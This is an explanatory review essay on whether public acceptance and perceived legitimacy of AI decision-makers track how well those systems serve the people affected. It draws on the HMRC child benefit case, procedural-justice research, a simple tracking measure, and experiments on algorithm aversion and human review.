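# Whether public acceptance of AI decision-makers tracks how aligned they are

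## What acceptance, legitimacy and alignment mean, and how tracking can be measured

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. These systems screen job applicants, score borrowers and check welfare claims. Researchers in psychology, law and political science have long studied why people accept or resist such decisions. Much of their evidence concerns things people can see, such as whether a human took part, what reasons were given and whether an appeal was possible. How well a system works is usually harder to see, so it is an open question whether people accept the systems that serve them well and reject the ones that do not.

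HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays child benefit and ran an automated anti-fraud system to find claimants who had moved abroad. According to the OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, the system relied on incomplete travel data, wrongly marked thousands of families as having emigrated and suspended their payments. Families who had come home by a different route were especially at risk. HMRC later stepped in to correct the errors.

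When a mother in that position has her payments stopped after a holiday, we can ask whether she accepts the decision or fights it, whether she believes HMRC had the right to stop her money on the strength of a computer match, whether HMRC did in fact have that right, and whether the system served the aims it should have served. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. She might wait quietly for the money while thinking the whole arrangement outrageous. Or she might think it proper for HMRC to check travel records by computer, but appeal because the match was wrong about her trip.

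### Acceptance, and two meanings of legitimacy

Acceptance is willingness to go along with a decision or a decision-maker, and researchers measure it through survey answers or behaviour. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that the decision-maker has the right to decide and that people ought to follow its decisions. The two usually go together, but not always. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States about both. On five-point scales, intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, and belief in the legitimacy of AI hiring averaged 2.85. The two measures had a correlation of 0.65, but 7.8% of the sample doubted that AI hiring was legitimate and still intended to apply to employers that use it.

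People need jobs, so an employer that receives many applications learns little about whether applicants think its system has the right to judge them. The mother whose child benefit was suspended has even less choice, because she cannot take her claim to another tax authority.

Normative legitimacy is actually having the right to decide, whatever anyone believes. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions keep confusing it with public belief. They trace the belief-based idea to the sociologist Max Weber, who grounded authority in people's belief in it, and they call it descriptive legitimacy, which is perceived legitimacy under another name. (What confers the actual right is a dispute among philosophers, with consent and democratic authorisation among the candidates.)

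Stone and Mittelstadt grant that public belief in an institution's legitimacy often follows its actual legitimacy and can then serve as a rough guide. But Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect worse mismatches with automated systems because people rarely re-examine an institution once they deal with it every day, software and large datasets give an impression of objectivity, and many systems are proprietary, which keeps outsiders from inspecting them. These are plausible reasons to expect a gap, but they don't provide an estimate of its size.

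Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean the belief itself. Abiri distinguishes it from alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. Legitimacy depends on who had the right to set those objectives and whether the people living under the system recognise that right. Abiri concludes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis, and offers social media as proof that alignment and legitimacy can diverge. Platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should govern online speech.

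The example is weaker than the point it supports. Wider access is a benefit, but a critic of the platforms could reply that their ranking systems never served users' aims very well, and that the public was reacting to this. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives a clearer example: a hypothetical system that classifies every benefit claim correctly, but whose claimants have no meaningful way to challenge the rule it applies. The system lacks contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision and getting it changed, and many people would deny that anyone has the right to govern them on those terms.

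### Why people accept decisions that go against them

The best-known explanation from psychology is procedural justice, which holds that people accept decisions more readily when the process treats them fairly. Tyler (2007), in *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, describes four things that people look for: voice, meaning a chance to tell their side before the decision; neutrality, which they judge from consistent rules and open reasoning; respect for their dignity and rights; and trustworthy motives, which they infer from signs that the official listened and cared. Tyler claims only that the process weighs more than outcome favourability (whether the ruling went their way) when people decide whether to go along with a ruling.

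Tyler and Yuen Huo tested this by interviewing 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police (86% of contacts) or the courts (14%). They scored deference by combining people's willingness to accept the decision, their satisfaction with how the case was handled, and their feelings about the official. Among people who had been to court, ratings of the procedure and trust in the authority together explained 79% of the variation in deference. Adding the favourability and fairness of the outcome raised this only to 82%. For the police, the figures were 84% and 85%.

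Those percentages are high partly because the two scores measure nearly the same thing. The deference score includes agreement with the statement that the situation "could have been handled better", and the trust score includes whether the official considered the person's views and needs. Somebody who came away annoyed will mark down both. MacCoun (2005) raises this concern about interview studies generally in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the field, and responds with evidence about behaviour. In several American federal courts, litigants had to go through arbitration first but could reject the arbitrator's award and insist on a trial. Data from nine states showed that their choice depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than on the size of the award (0.20). These litigants had money at stake, and the size of the award was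 a matter of record. The size of the effect is debatable, but there is little doubt that it exists, since MacCoun reports that researchers have found it in experiments and surveys across North America, Europe and Asia.

In all this work, people respond to how fair the process seemed to them. If HMRC had sent the mother a courteous letter that named the travel record, explained the rule and gave her a number to ring, then on Tyler's account she would have been readier to accept the suspension, even though the record was still wrong. MacCoun concludes that the same psychology that helps keep government peaceful also leaves people open to manipulation and exploitation.

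People can come to see a decision as more legitimate even when it goes against their preferences. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer collects people's personal experiences of a policy issue and an interactive display shows them beside predicted support for the policy. In a randomised trial with 181 participants, all of whom had faced a decision that went against their stated preferences, using the display raised perceived legitimacy and trust. Fulay's aim of helping the losing side understand why others wanted the result is respectable, but an operator with worse motives could use the same method to make unwelcome decisions seem more legitimate.

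### Participation, process and results

Political scientists also divide the sources of legitimacy by the stage at which each one enters. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) distinguishes three. Input legitimacy comes from citizens participating by voting, voicing demands and having representatives. Output legitimacy comes from policies that work and fit what citizens value. Fritz Scharpf set out that pair in 1999, borrowing the terms from David Easton, who had described politics as a system that turns citizens' demands into government decisions. Easton had said little about what went on inside the system. Schmidt fills that gap with throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process: whether officials answer for what they do, whether outsiders can see how they reach decisions, and whether officials consult the people concerned.

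The scheme comes from debates about the European Union, but it applies fairly easily to child benefit. Input legitimacy would depend on whether elected representatives approved the use of travel data and whether families had any say in it. Throughput legitimacy would depend on whether the mother could find out which record counted against her and reach an official who could correct it. Output legitimacy would depend on whether the system stopped payments to people who had left the country and left everyone else alone. Schmidt admits that the boundaries between the three are unclear in places, and stresses that a gain or loss in one affects the others.

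Of the three kinds of legitimacy, output legitimacy is closest to alignment. Procedural justice is mainly part of throughput legitimacy, so an agency can improve its standing with the public by fixing its procedures, even if its results don't change.

### Aligned with whom

Alignment is the degree to which a system's decisions serve the aims and values of the people they should serve. Calling a system aligned requires saying whom it is aligned with. In the child benefit case, there are at least four candidates. The user, a caseworker, wants to get through the day's files with decisions that will survive a complaint. The affected person, the mother, wants the money the law gives her. The agency wants less fraud and error at a tolerable cost. The public wants the benefit to reach those entitled to it, and also pays for it.

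These aims can conflict even when the software does what its makers intended. If HMRC lowers the amount of evidence the system needs before it stops a payment, the system will catch more claimants who have emigrated but also cut off more families who never left. If the agency judges itself by money saved, this change brings the system closer to the agency's aims but further from the mother's.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar point about credit scores. A loan officer who relies on a score risks the borrower defaulting, while the applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve or charged a higher interest rate on it. A person can trust the same score with the first risk and distrust it with the second. Jacovi and colleagues therefore insist that anyone discussing trust in an AI must specify the "contract", meaning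 the particular behaviour the person is counting on.

A system's supplier can also gain influence over the decisions it is used to make. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of COMPAS, a tool that assesses the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial in the United States. When judges began to use it, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over decisions about people's liberty that had previously belonged to the state. A system that agrees with the organisation running it can still harm people outside that organisation. A lender's AI, for example, could agree with the lender in every case and still harm the applicants it turns down. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which develops ways to measure whether an AI reasons as a particular organisation does, warns that others could use the same methods to align AI with organisations whose policies are discriminatory or harmful.

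### A simple measure of tracking

Once somebody has said whose aims count, tracking becomes something one can calculate. Acceptance tracks alignment when people accept aligned systems more often than misaligned ones, and the obvious measure is the difference between the two rates:

tracking = P(accepted given aligned) − P(accepted given misaligned)

P is a probability, or a share of cases. The measure equals 1 if people accept every aligned system and no misaligned one, 0 if they accept both kinds at the same rate, and less than 0 if they accept misaligned systems more often.

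In a hypothetical set of 100 systems, 80 are aligned with the people they decide about and 20 are not. An indifferent public and a discerning public each accept 75 of the 100.

| | Indifferent public | Discerning public |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Misaligned systems accepted, out of 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Tracking | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625 |
| Misaligned share of the 75 accepted | 20% | 6.7% |
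| Aligned share of the 25 rejected | 80% | 40% |

Acceptance is 75% in both cases, so a poll that measured only acceptance would miss the difference between the two publics. With the indifferent public, 20% of the accepted systems are misaligned, the same share as if systems were picked at random, compared with 6.7% with the discerning public. The last two rows of the table count misplaced acceptance (accepting a misaligned system) and misplaced rejection (rejecting an aligned one). These correspond to overtrust and undertrust in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026).

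Good tracking does not by itself make acceptance safe to rely on, because the result also depends on how many bad systems there are to begin with. If m is the share of all systems that are misaligned, then

misaligned share of accepted systems = m × P(accepted given misaligned) ÷ [m × P(accepted given misaligned) + (1 − m) × P(accepted given aligned)]

If the same discerning public judged 200 systems, of which only 40 were aligned, it would accept 35 of the aligned systems and 40 of the 160 misaligned ones. It would again accept 75 systems, and tracking would still be 0.625, but now 53% of the accepted systems would be misaligned.

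The measure has other limits. It classifies systems as aligned or not, although alignment comes in degrees, so someone has to choose a cutoff. It also doesn't show what causes acceptance. Suppose careful agencies happen to have an official sign their decisions, careless ones don't, and people accept any signed decision. Tracking will be positive, but it will disappear once the careless agencies add signatures too. Jacovi and colleagues propose a stricter test, which counts trust as warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can check this by changing how trustworthy the system is and seeing whether people's trust changes too.

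### What experiments can measure

Most of the evidence on acceptance comes from vignette experiments, in which the researcher writes a short account of a decision and varies one detail. Half of the participants might read that an officer stopped a family's child benefit, and the other half that a computer did. Everyone then rates how fair or acceptable the decision was. Because the versions are assigned at random, any difference between the average ratings beyond sampling error must come from that detail.

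A conjoint experiment varies many details at once. Wang and colleagues showed each job seeker eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which of the two they would rather face. Each system had six attributes. One was who decides: the AI alone, a human with AI suggestions, or a human after the AI has screened out some applicants. Another was the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%). The other four were features that could be present or absent: an explanation, a human alternative from the start, human re-review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias. A computer set each attribute at random and independently of the rest, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changes the chance that people choose a system, averaged over all combinations of the others. For instance, cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised that chance by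 28.5 percentage points.

The last figure, 0.285, is the difference in how often job seekers chose a system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants and one that wrongly rejects 30%. If the first counts as aligned with applicants and the second as misaligned, the experiment shows that acceptance tracks alignment when people are told the error rates. This is useful to know, and few studies vary performance at all. But the experiment doesn't show that people can recognise the better system themselves, because the error rates were printed on the screen. A real applicant who gets a rejection letter can't tell whether the system turns away one qualified person in ten or three in ten.

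The format has limits, most of which Wang and colleagues point out. The choices were hypothetical. Participants couldn't reject both systems, so they chose exactly half of them however bad they were, although separate ratings of acceptability gave a similar ordering. Participants saw that re-review was available, but not whether the reviewer would read the file. MacCoun observes that studies of real disputes, like the arbitration research, are more realistic but make it harder to tell what caused what.

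To measure tracking directly, a researcher would need systems that differ in quality, an independent check on that quality, and participants who see only what they would see in real life. Some experiments on trust calibration, which give people a working system of known accuracy, come close to this. Nobody has assembled the data for most public systems.

There is an indirect route, and it makes the experiments with descriptions more useful than they first appear. Call any visible feature from which people judge what they cannot check a cue. A signature is one, and so is a letter of reasons. If a cue raises acceptance by the same amount wherever it appears, and aligned and misaligned systems differ in nothing else that people can see, then

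tracking = effect of the cue on acceptance × (share of aligned systems with the cue − share of misaligned systems with the cue)

If a human signature raises acceptance by 0.3, and 90% of aligned systems carry one compared with 40% of misaligned systems, then tracking is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.15. If every system carries a signature, tracking is zero, however much signatures raise acceptance. Vignette and conjoint experiments can measure the effect of a signature on acceptance, but measuring how much more often aligned systems carry one requires studying the systems themselves.

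## How people rate the same decision when an AI makes it

The most obvious cue is who made the decision. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) measured its effect by attributing the same loan predictions to either a person or a computer.

The participants were 179 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten profiles of loan applicants, adapted from a German dataset of past loans, along with a prediction of whether each applicant would repay. For each profile, the participant guessed whether the prediction was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and then rated the prediction. About half of the participants read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions and the rest read that a "statistical model" had, with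 everything else kept the same.

Eight of the ten applicants had repaid, and in every version the predictor wrongly rejected four of those eight. In the unbiased version, the four were two men and two women. In the biased version, all four were women, so the predictor rejected every woman and made no mistakes about the men.

By the end, participants rated the model lower than the analyst. The gap was 0.33 standard deviations for fairness, 0.27 for accuracy, 0.41 for how well people understood the predictions, and 0.53 for whether their own bank should use the predictor. A standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The gap in understanding is odd, because neither the analyst nor the model gave reasons.

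Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally until the first wrong prediction, then rated the model lower. The gap was widest when the error was part of the pattern of bias against women. In that case, the model's accuracy rating fell 0.71 standard deviations further than the analyst's, and its fairness rating fell 0.43 further. After an unbiased error, the differences were smaller and could have been due to chance. Each of the four groups had about 45 people, so the contrast between biased and unbiased errors is less certain than the overall gap between the model and the analyst.

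The bias was real, so people were not necessarily too hard on the model. Participants who saw the analyst rated biased errors no more harshly than unbiased ones, and two who had watched the analyst turn down every woman wrote that the analyst was fair. Among the comments that the researchers could classify, 8 of 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 4 of 44 about the analyst. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people were more likely to overlook bias in a person than in a model.

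### Judges, budgets and assurances of accuracy

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked whether Americans would see an AI judge as fair. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 people one of three stories about John Smith, who wants a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a light sentence for manslaughter. He loses every time. In some versions a human judge or arbitrator decides, and in others an algorithm does. The researchers described both as highly competent. In the bail story, for example, participants read either that the judges were "very experienced" or that the algorithm used "advanced statistical and machine learning techniques". Both groups read that the decision-maker could predict the risks very accurately.

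On a seven-point scale, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair on average. The gap was about the same for the camera and the prison sentence, which is surprising if people object to AI mainly when the stakes are high or the judgment is moral. In a second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the gap was 0.58.

Chen and colleagues also varied whether John got a hearing and whether the decision was interpretable. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm to consider. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart that let John work out how much each factor had counted. In the larger experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points and interpretability by 0.30. Together, these effects are about the size of the gap, and people rated an AI judge that offered both as no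 less fair than a human judge who offered neither.

However, human judges gained at least as much from the same improvements. The human judge led by about 0.52 points when neither judge held a hearing and by about 0.65 when both did, though the difference between the two leads could be chance. An AI judge catches up only where the human procedure is worse. Plenty of human decisions do come without a hearing or a clear explanation, and Chen and colleagues suggest that AI might supply both more cheaply.

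They also asked participants how accurate, thorough and understanding the decision-maker was, and whether John would feel he had had his say. People thought the algorithm was less accurate than the judge, despite what they had just read. In a statistical analysis, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the fairness gap, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and having a say for only 2%. These shares rest on strong assumptions. For example, someone who already dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it as less accurate for that reason.

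People can also think worse of a result when the result itself hasn't changed. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich (2020, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*) showed 572 members of a German volunteer panel a short text about the European Union's annual budget, with a pie chart of the spending. Everyone saw the same chart, but one group read that EU politicians decide the budget, another that an AI-based system would decide it alone, and a third that politicians would pass a budget suggested by the AI. The researchers made clear that the AI versions were only possibilities.

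The table gives their results for the kinds of legitimacy that Schmidt distinguishes. Each figure is the difference from the group that read about politicians alone, roughly in points on a five-point scale.

| | AI alone | AI suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy (citizens can take part and have influence) | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Throughput legitimacy (the process is fair and appropriate) | −0.35 | no significant difference |
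| Output legitimacy: the budget will achieve its goals | −0.22 | no significant difference |
| Output legitimacy: acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | no significant difference |

Respondents expected the same division of money to do less for the environment, transport links and the economy when an AI, rather than politicians, had drawn it up. Starke and Lünich had predicted that the AI would do better on both measures of output, because people often think of computers as objective. The AI's rating fell furthest below the politicians' on input legitimacy, even though the politicians averaged only 1.90 out of 5 on that measure.

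The sample was older and better educated than the German public. Some respondents also may not have pictured full automation, since those who read about the AI deciding alone still rated the role of politicians at 2.63 out of 5. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly people would react to an AI with no politicians involved.

### The average penalty

All three of these studies asked about unfamiliar software in a setting that few participants work in. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) covers one field more broadly, combining 365 results from 73 samples with a total of 24,578 people. The studies date from 2019 to 2025 and involved software for tasks such as screening applications, conducting job interviews and guiding careers. Reactions did not differ significantly by whether a study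 called the software AI, an algorithm or automation.

On average, people reacted less favourably when an algorithm made the decision (a correlation of −0.13). This means a randomly chosen person who judged a human's decision would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who judged an algorithm's about 57 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. The gap was somewhat larger for trust (−0.20) than for fairness (−0.13). People also found organisations that used algorithms less attractive to work for (−0.16).

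The penalty was larger when the algorithm made the decision (average correlation −0.16) than when it supported a human decision (−0.04, indistinguishable from zero). But people thought no better of an employer whose algorithm only advised than of one whose algorithm decided. The penalty was also larger when people received the algorithm's decision than when they worked with the algorithm. The type of task made no significant difference, which fits the finding that a camera refund and a prison sentence produced similar gaps.

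The meta-analysis covers only staff management, so it doesn't show what claimants think of a benefits agency. It also combines studies with very different results. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Moritz and colleagues estimate, more than a quarter of them favour the algorithm.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Surveys that ask about AI in general often find that people consider it fair. *Who Is the Fairest of Them All?* (2020), by Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, asked people whether a human or an "artificial intelligence/computer" would make the fairer decision. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such research, 54% chose the AI and 33% the human. The question did not specify a decision, and respondents may have been thinking of a machine unaffected by favouritism or mood.

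In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) gave people a real choice between a human and an algorithmic decision-maker, with money at stake. They recruited 212 participants, nearly all students, from a pool at the University of Hamburg. Participants earned tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros) and talent (solving a puzzle). The researchers then paired them up, and each participant could ask for either an uninvolved person or an algorithm to divide the pair's earnings fairly. The algorithm drew on several hundred people's answers about what a fair division would be.

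Participants chose the algorithm about 64% of the time. To test whether they wanted an impartial judge, the researchers had first asked everyone to pick one of two paintings, a standard way of creating groups in the laboratory. Some participants then learned whether the human decision-maker shared their taste or their partner's. If people choose algorithms to escape bias, those whose partner shared the decision-maker's taste should have chosen the algorithm more often. They chose it 64.6% of the time, compared with 63.4% for those who shared the decision-maker's taste themselves, so the prospect of bias made almost no difference. But a preference between paintings is a mild division, and the result may not apply to people who expect prejudice.

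After seeing the decisions, participants were slightly more satisfied with those a human had made. This was partly because the algorithm drew its decisions at random from the survey answers, separately for luck, effort and talent, so its decisions for a single pair could contradict each other. About 13% of the algorithm's decisions fitted no consistent idea of fairness, compared with 3% of the human decisions, and participants strongly disliked such decisions. But a small preference for the human remained after the researchers accounted for this inconsistency and for how much money people had won or lost.

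The result resembles that of the loan experiment, where people rated the model as highly as the analyst until it made a mistake. In both cases, people rated the algorithm favorably before they had seen its failings. A government that polls the public before introducing a system may therefore find more support than it will have a year later.

Acceptance also depends on which human the AI would replace. *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence* (Gaozhao and Wright, 2022) reports an American experiment in which people chose who should check welfare applications for eligibility and completeness. The options were AI reviewers and officials whose race, sex and training varied at random. Participants of all races generally preferred a Black woman with five or six years of training. Black participants especially wanted a Black official, but when none was available, they showed no clear preference between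 an AI and an official of another race. Overall, participants expected the AI to be more efficient than an official but less able to apply equity.

Political scientists use the term "symbolic representation" for the idea that people may trust an office more when its staff resemble them, even if its policies stay the same. A claimant who has never dealt with such staff has less reason to prefer a human decision-maker to an AI. Gaozhao and Wright cite Miller and Keiser (2021), who found that disadvantaged communities preferred simple automation in policing, a service with which they have a history of conflict. An experiment that compares "a judge" with "an algorithm" averages over these differences, because each participant pictures a judge from their own experience or imagination.

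### When the penalty is a mistake

A penalty for AI becomes a mistake when people apply it to good and bad systems alike. The discerning public in the earlier example judged 100 systems, of which 80 were aligned with the people they decided about. It accepted 70 of the aligned systems and 5 of the 20 misaligned ones. If an AI label on every system lowered both acceptance rates by 15 percentage points, the public would accept 58 aligned systems and 2 misaligned ones. The 15-point figure is only for illustration, because most of the experiments measured ratings, not acceptance.

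Tracking is still 0.625, since both rates fell by the same amount. But the public now wrongly rejects 22 aligned systems where it used to reject 10, and in return it has avoided 3 misaligned ones. In general, with m again as the share of misaligned systems and d as the drop in acceptance, among N systems

additional misplaced rejections = d × (1 − m) × N

misplaced acceptances avoided = d × m × N

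If one system in five is misaligned, the penalty leads people to reject four aligned systems for every misaligned one. The penalty could still be worthwhile if accepting a misaligned system does more than four times as much damage as rejecting an aligned one. This is plausible, since a faulty benefits system can cut off thousands of families at once. The damage from rejecting an aligned system depends on what replaces it. In the loan experiment, a bank that replaced the model with the analyst would have gained nothing, because the analyst made the same errors.

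The penalty can still be defended, because people seldom know how good a decision-maker is and the label "AI" may be useful evidence. If AI systems in some field make worse decisions than officials, a claimant who knows nothing else about a decision has reason to trust the AI less. But the preference for humans helps acceptance track alignment only if aligned decision-makers are human more often than misaligned ones are, and it makes tracking worse if the AI systems are the better ones.

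If the label only stands in for missing information, the penalty should shrink once people have that information. Some evidence supports this. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* reports a survey in which people chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time, and cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected their choices. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen found that acceptance depended on the benefits and on how much control people kept, not on whether a human or a computer decided, according to AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023). In the robot court experiment, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more than half of the gap, if the analysis's assumptions hold.

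The loan experiment is harder to reconcile with the defence. Participants could see whether each prediction had come true, the analyst and the model had the same record, and the gap grew as participants saw more evidence. One could answer that an error means more when a model makes it. A model applies the same rule to everybody, so a mistake about one woman may be a mistake about all women like her, while an analyst's mistake may be a one-off. This would explain why people reacted so strongly to the model's bias, but not why they found its predictions harder to understand or why they were so lenient with an analyst who turned down women just as regularly.

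Participants in the robot court study read that the algorithm was highly accurate and doubted it anyway. Their doubt was reasonable, because they had only the researchers' word, which is a weak substitute for a track record. Members of the public usually have only the agency's word. But the participants doubted the judge less based on the same kind of assurance, which is harder to defend.

The label is also very coarse evidence. In these studies it covered a credit-scoring model, a bail algorithm, software that interviews job applicants and an imaginary system for dividing up the EU budget. People can infer little about one of these from experience with another. The court and budget experiments took place between 2019 and 2021, and a judgment about AI that was sound then may not hold for later systems. Even when the label is accurate about the average system, anyone who relies on it alone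 will turn down better-than-average systems.

This argument about evidence does not explain the loss of input legitimacy in the budget experiment. Respondents rated how much people like them could influence the budget, and voters can remove politicians but not an algorithm. Someone who rates the AI lower for that reason is not judging the quality of its budget, so a better budget would not change their mind.

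## What human involvement adds to acceptance and to the decision

In the EU budget experiment, the AI lost much less legitimacy when it only suggested a budget and politicians passed it. In a hybrid decision like this, a human consults an AI recommendation and keeps the final say, and so can change both the decision and how people receive it. If HMRC had made a caseworker approve every suspension of child benefit, the mother might have been more willing to accept hers. The caseworker might also have phoned her, learned that she was back from her holiday and let her payments continue. But a caseworker who approved each match after a ten-second glance could have made her more willing to accept the suspension without making it any less likely.

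### Judges who review an algorithm

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Depending on the version, the decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept final authority. The researchers also varied whether the judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, both with and without an algorithm, according to the University of Hong Kong's seminar summary of the study, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026).

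People rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human, as they had in the robot court experiments. Adding even a brief human review closed the gap. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar result in a smaller experiment with 264 people. Participants rated an AI judge lower than a human judge on the fairness of the procedure and of the treatment people received, but rated a hybrid decision much like a human one. An experiment of that size could have missed a modest difference between hybrid and human decisions, which is less likely in the larger experiment, with several thousand participants.

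The hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), which describes an earlier stage of the work with one experiment, adds that Black participants saw a smaller difference between robot and human courts than White participants did, so the reviewer had a smaller gap to close among them. One possible explanation is that a judge's involvement reassures people only as far as they trust judges, which would fit the welfare experiment in which Black participants showed no clear preference between an AI and an official of another race. If so, human review does least to reassure the groups with the worst experience of the courts.

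### Thorough review and occasional review

An older experiment suggests that people do care how much the human reviewer does. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate procedures for three public decisions: where the police should search people for weapons, whom a school should admit, and where to settle refugees so that they find work. Each participant read about all three decisions, with the same division of labour between human and algorithm in each.

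In one version, officials analysed the case and decided alone. In another, an algorithm decided and nobody could override it. Two hybrid versions used both. Under thorough review, the official "will always conduct his or her own analysis" before deciding. Under occasional review, the decision would "usually be based on the computer algorithm alone", and the official would analyse only some cases. The table gives the average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

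| | Human alone | Algorithm with thorough review | Algorithm with occasional review | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

People rated thorough review highest in every setting, though its lead over an all-human school admissions board could be due to chance. Across the three settings combined, occasional review scored about as well as humans alone, but it scored worse in school admissions, where people seem to have valued the board's own judgment. In policing, people rated an officer deciding alone as low as a fully automated decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police abuses, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had lowered trust in officers.

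The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because in both, people found light human involvement roughly as fair as an entirely human procedure. They differ on whether thorough review makes the procedure seem fairer still, and their designs may help explain why. In the court experiments, the judge always reviewed the case, either quickly or carefully. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach compared an official who repeated the algorithm's work every time with one who usually did nothing. This contrast was wider, and their text spelled it out, so it was harder to overlook. People may also assume that a judge can quickly see what matters in a case, while few know how well an immigration officer predicts who will find work in which town. Neither study tested these explanations.

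Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested whether people like thorough review partly because they think it is more accurate. Participants rated the accuracy of thorough review at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 5.0 for occasional review, 4.9 for humans alone and 4.8 for the algorithm alone. Once the researchers controlled for these beliefs, the fairness advantage of thorough review over a human alone fell from 0.25 points to 0.11, while the algorithm's disadvantage fell only from 0.25 to 0.21. The result for the algorithm conflicts with the robot court experiments, where Chen and colleagues found that beliefs about accuracy accounted for more than a quarter of the gap. But people who prefer thorough review seem to do so largely because they expect better decisions from it.

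### How much error a reviewer excuses

If people value a reviewer because they expect fewer mistakes, the reviewer's presence should matter less once they know how many mistakes remain. In a survey reported in *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022), 294 Americans each read 30 short descriptions of a computer program making a public decision: which potholes to mend, how to fund schools, where to send police patrols, which health services patients receive, or whom to release on parole. Each description stated what share of the decisions had turned out wrong, from 10% to 50%, and whether the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision, notified citizens that a program was deciding, or done neither. Participants moved a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

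Programs with a human overseer received an average rating of 8.9, programs with notice −3.9, and programs with neither −26.4. A separate group of 305 people gave decisions by humans an average rating of −8.7. Half of the decisions in the survey drew on data about people's web browsing, and participants objected far more strongly when humans used that data, so these averages do not show that people generally prefer an overseen program to a human.

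Each additional ten percentage points of wrong decisions lowered a program's rating by 10.8 points. An overseer raised the rating by 11.1 points compared with notice alone, enough to offset about ten more wrong decisions in every hundred. Compared with neither an overseer nor notice, it raised the rating by about 34 points. By these estimates, people would find a program that is wrong 40% of the time and has an overseer about as legitimate as one that is wrong 10% of the time and has neither.

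The descriptions did not specify what the overseer did, so some participants may have assumed that the overseer would correct the mistakes they had just read about. In the condition with neither safeguard, participants were also told outright that both were absent. Real agencies seldom disclose this, so the comparison with notice is more realistic. Even so, the mere mention of a professional made up for a substantial and openly stated difference in quality. The effect was largest where mistakes do the most harm, at 19 points for parole and 17 for policing. For potholes it was 2 points, which could be chance.

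### What people believe about the reviewer

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied what people think a human reviewer adds when a city uses an algorithm to find illegal holiday lets. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then ran an experiment with 223 participants. Some participants read that the process was fully automatic, and others read that a human worked with the algorithm. The researchers asked about the decision-maker's ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the people concerned) and integrity (adherence to acceptable principles).

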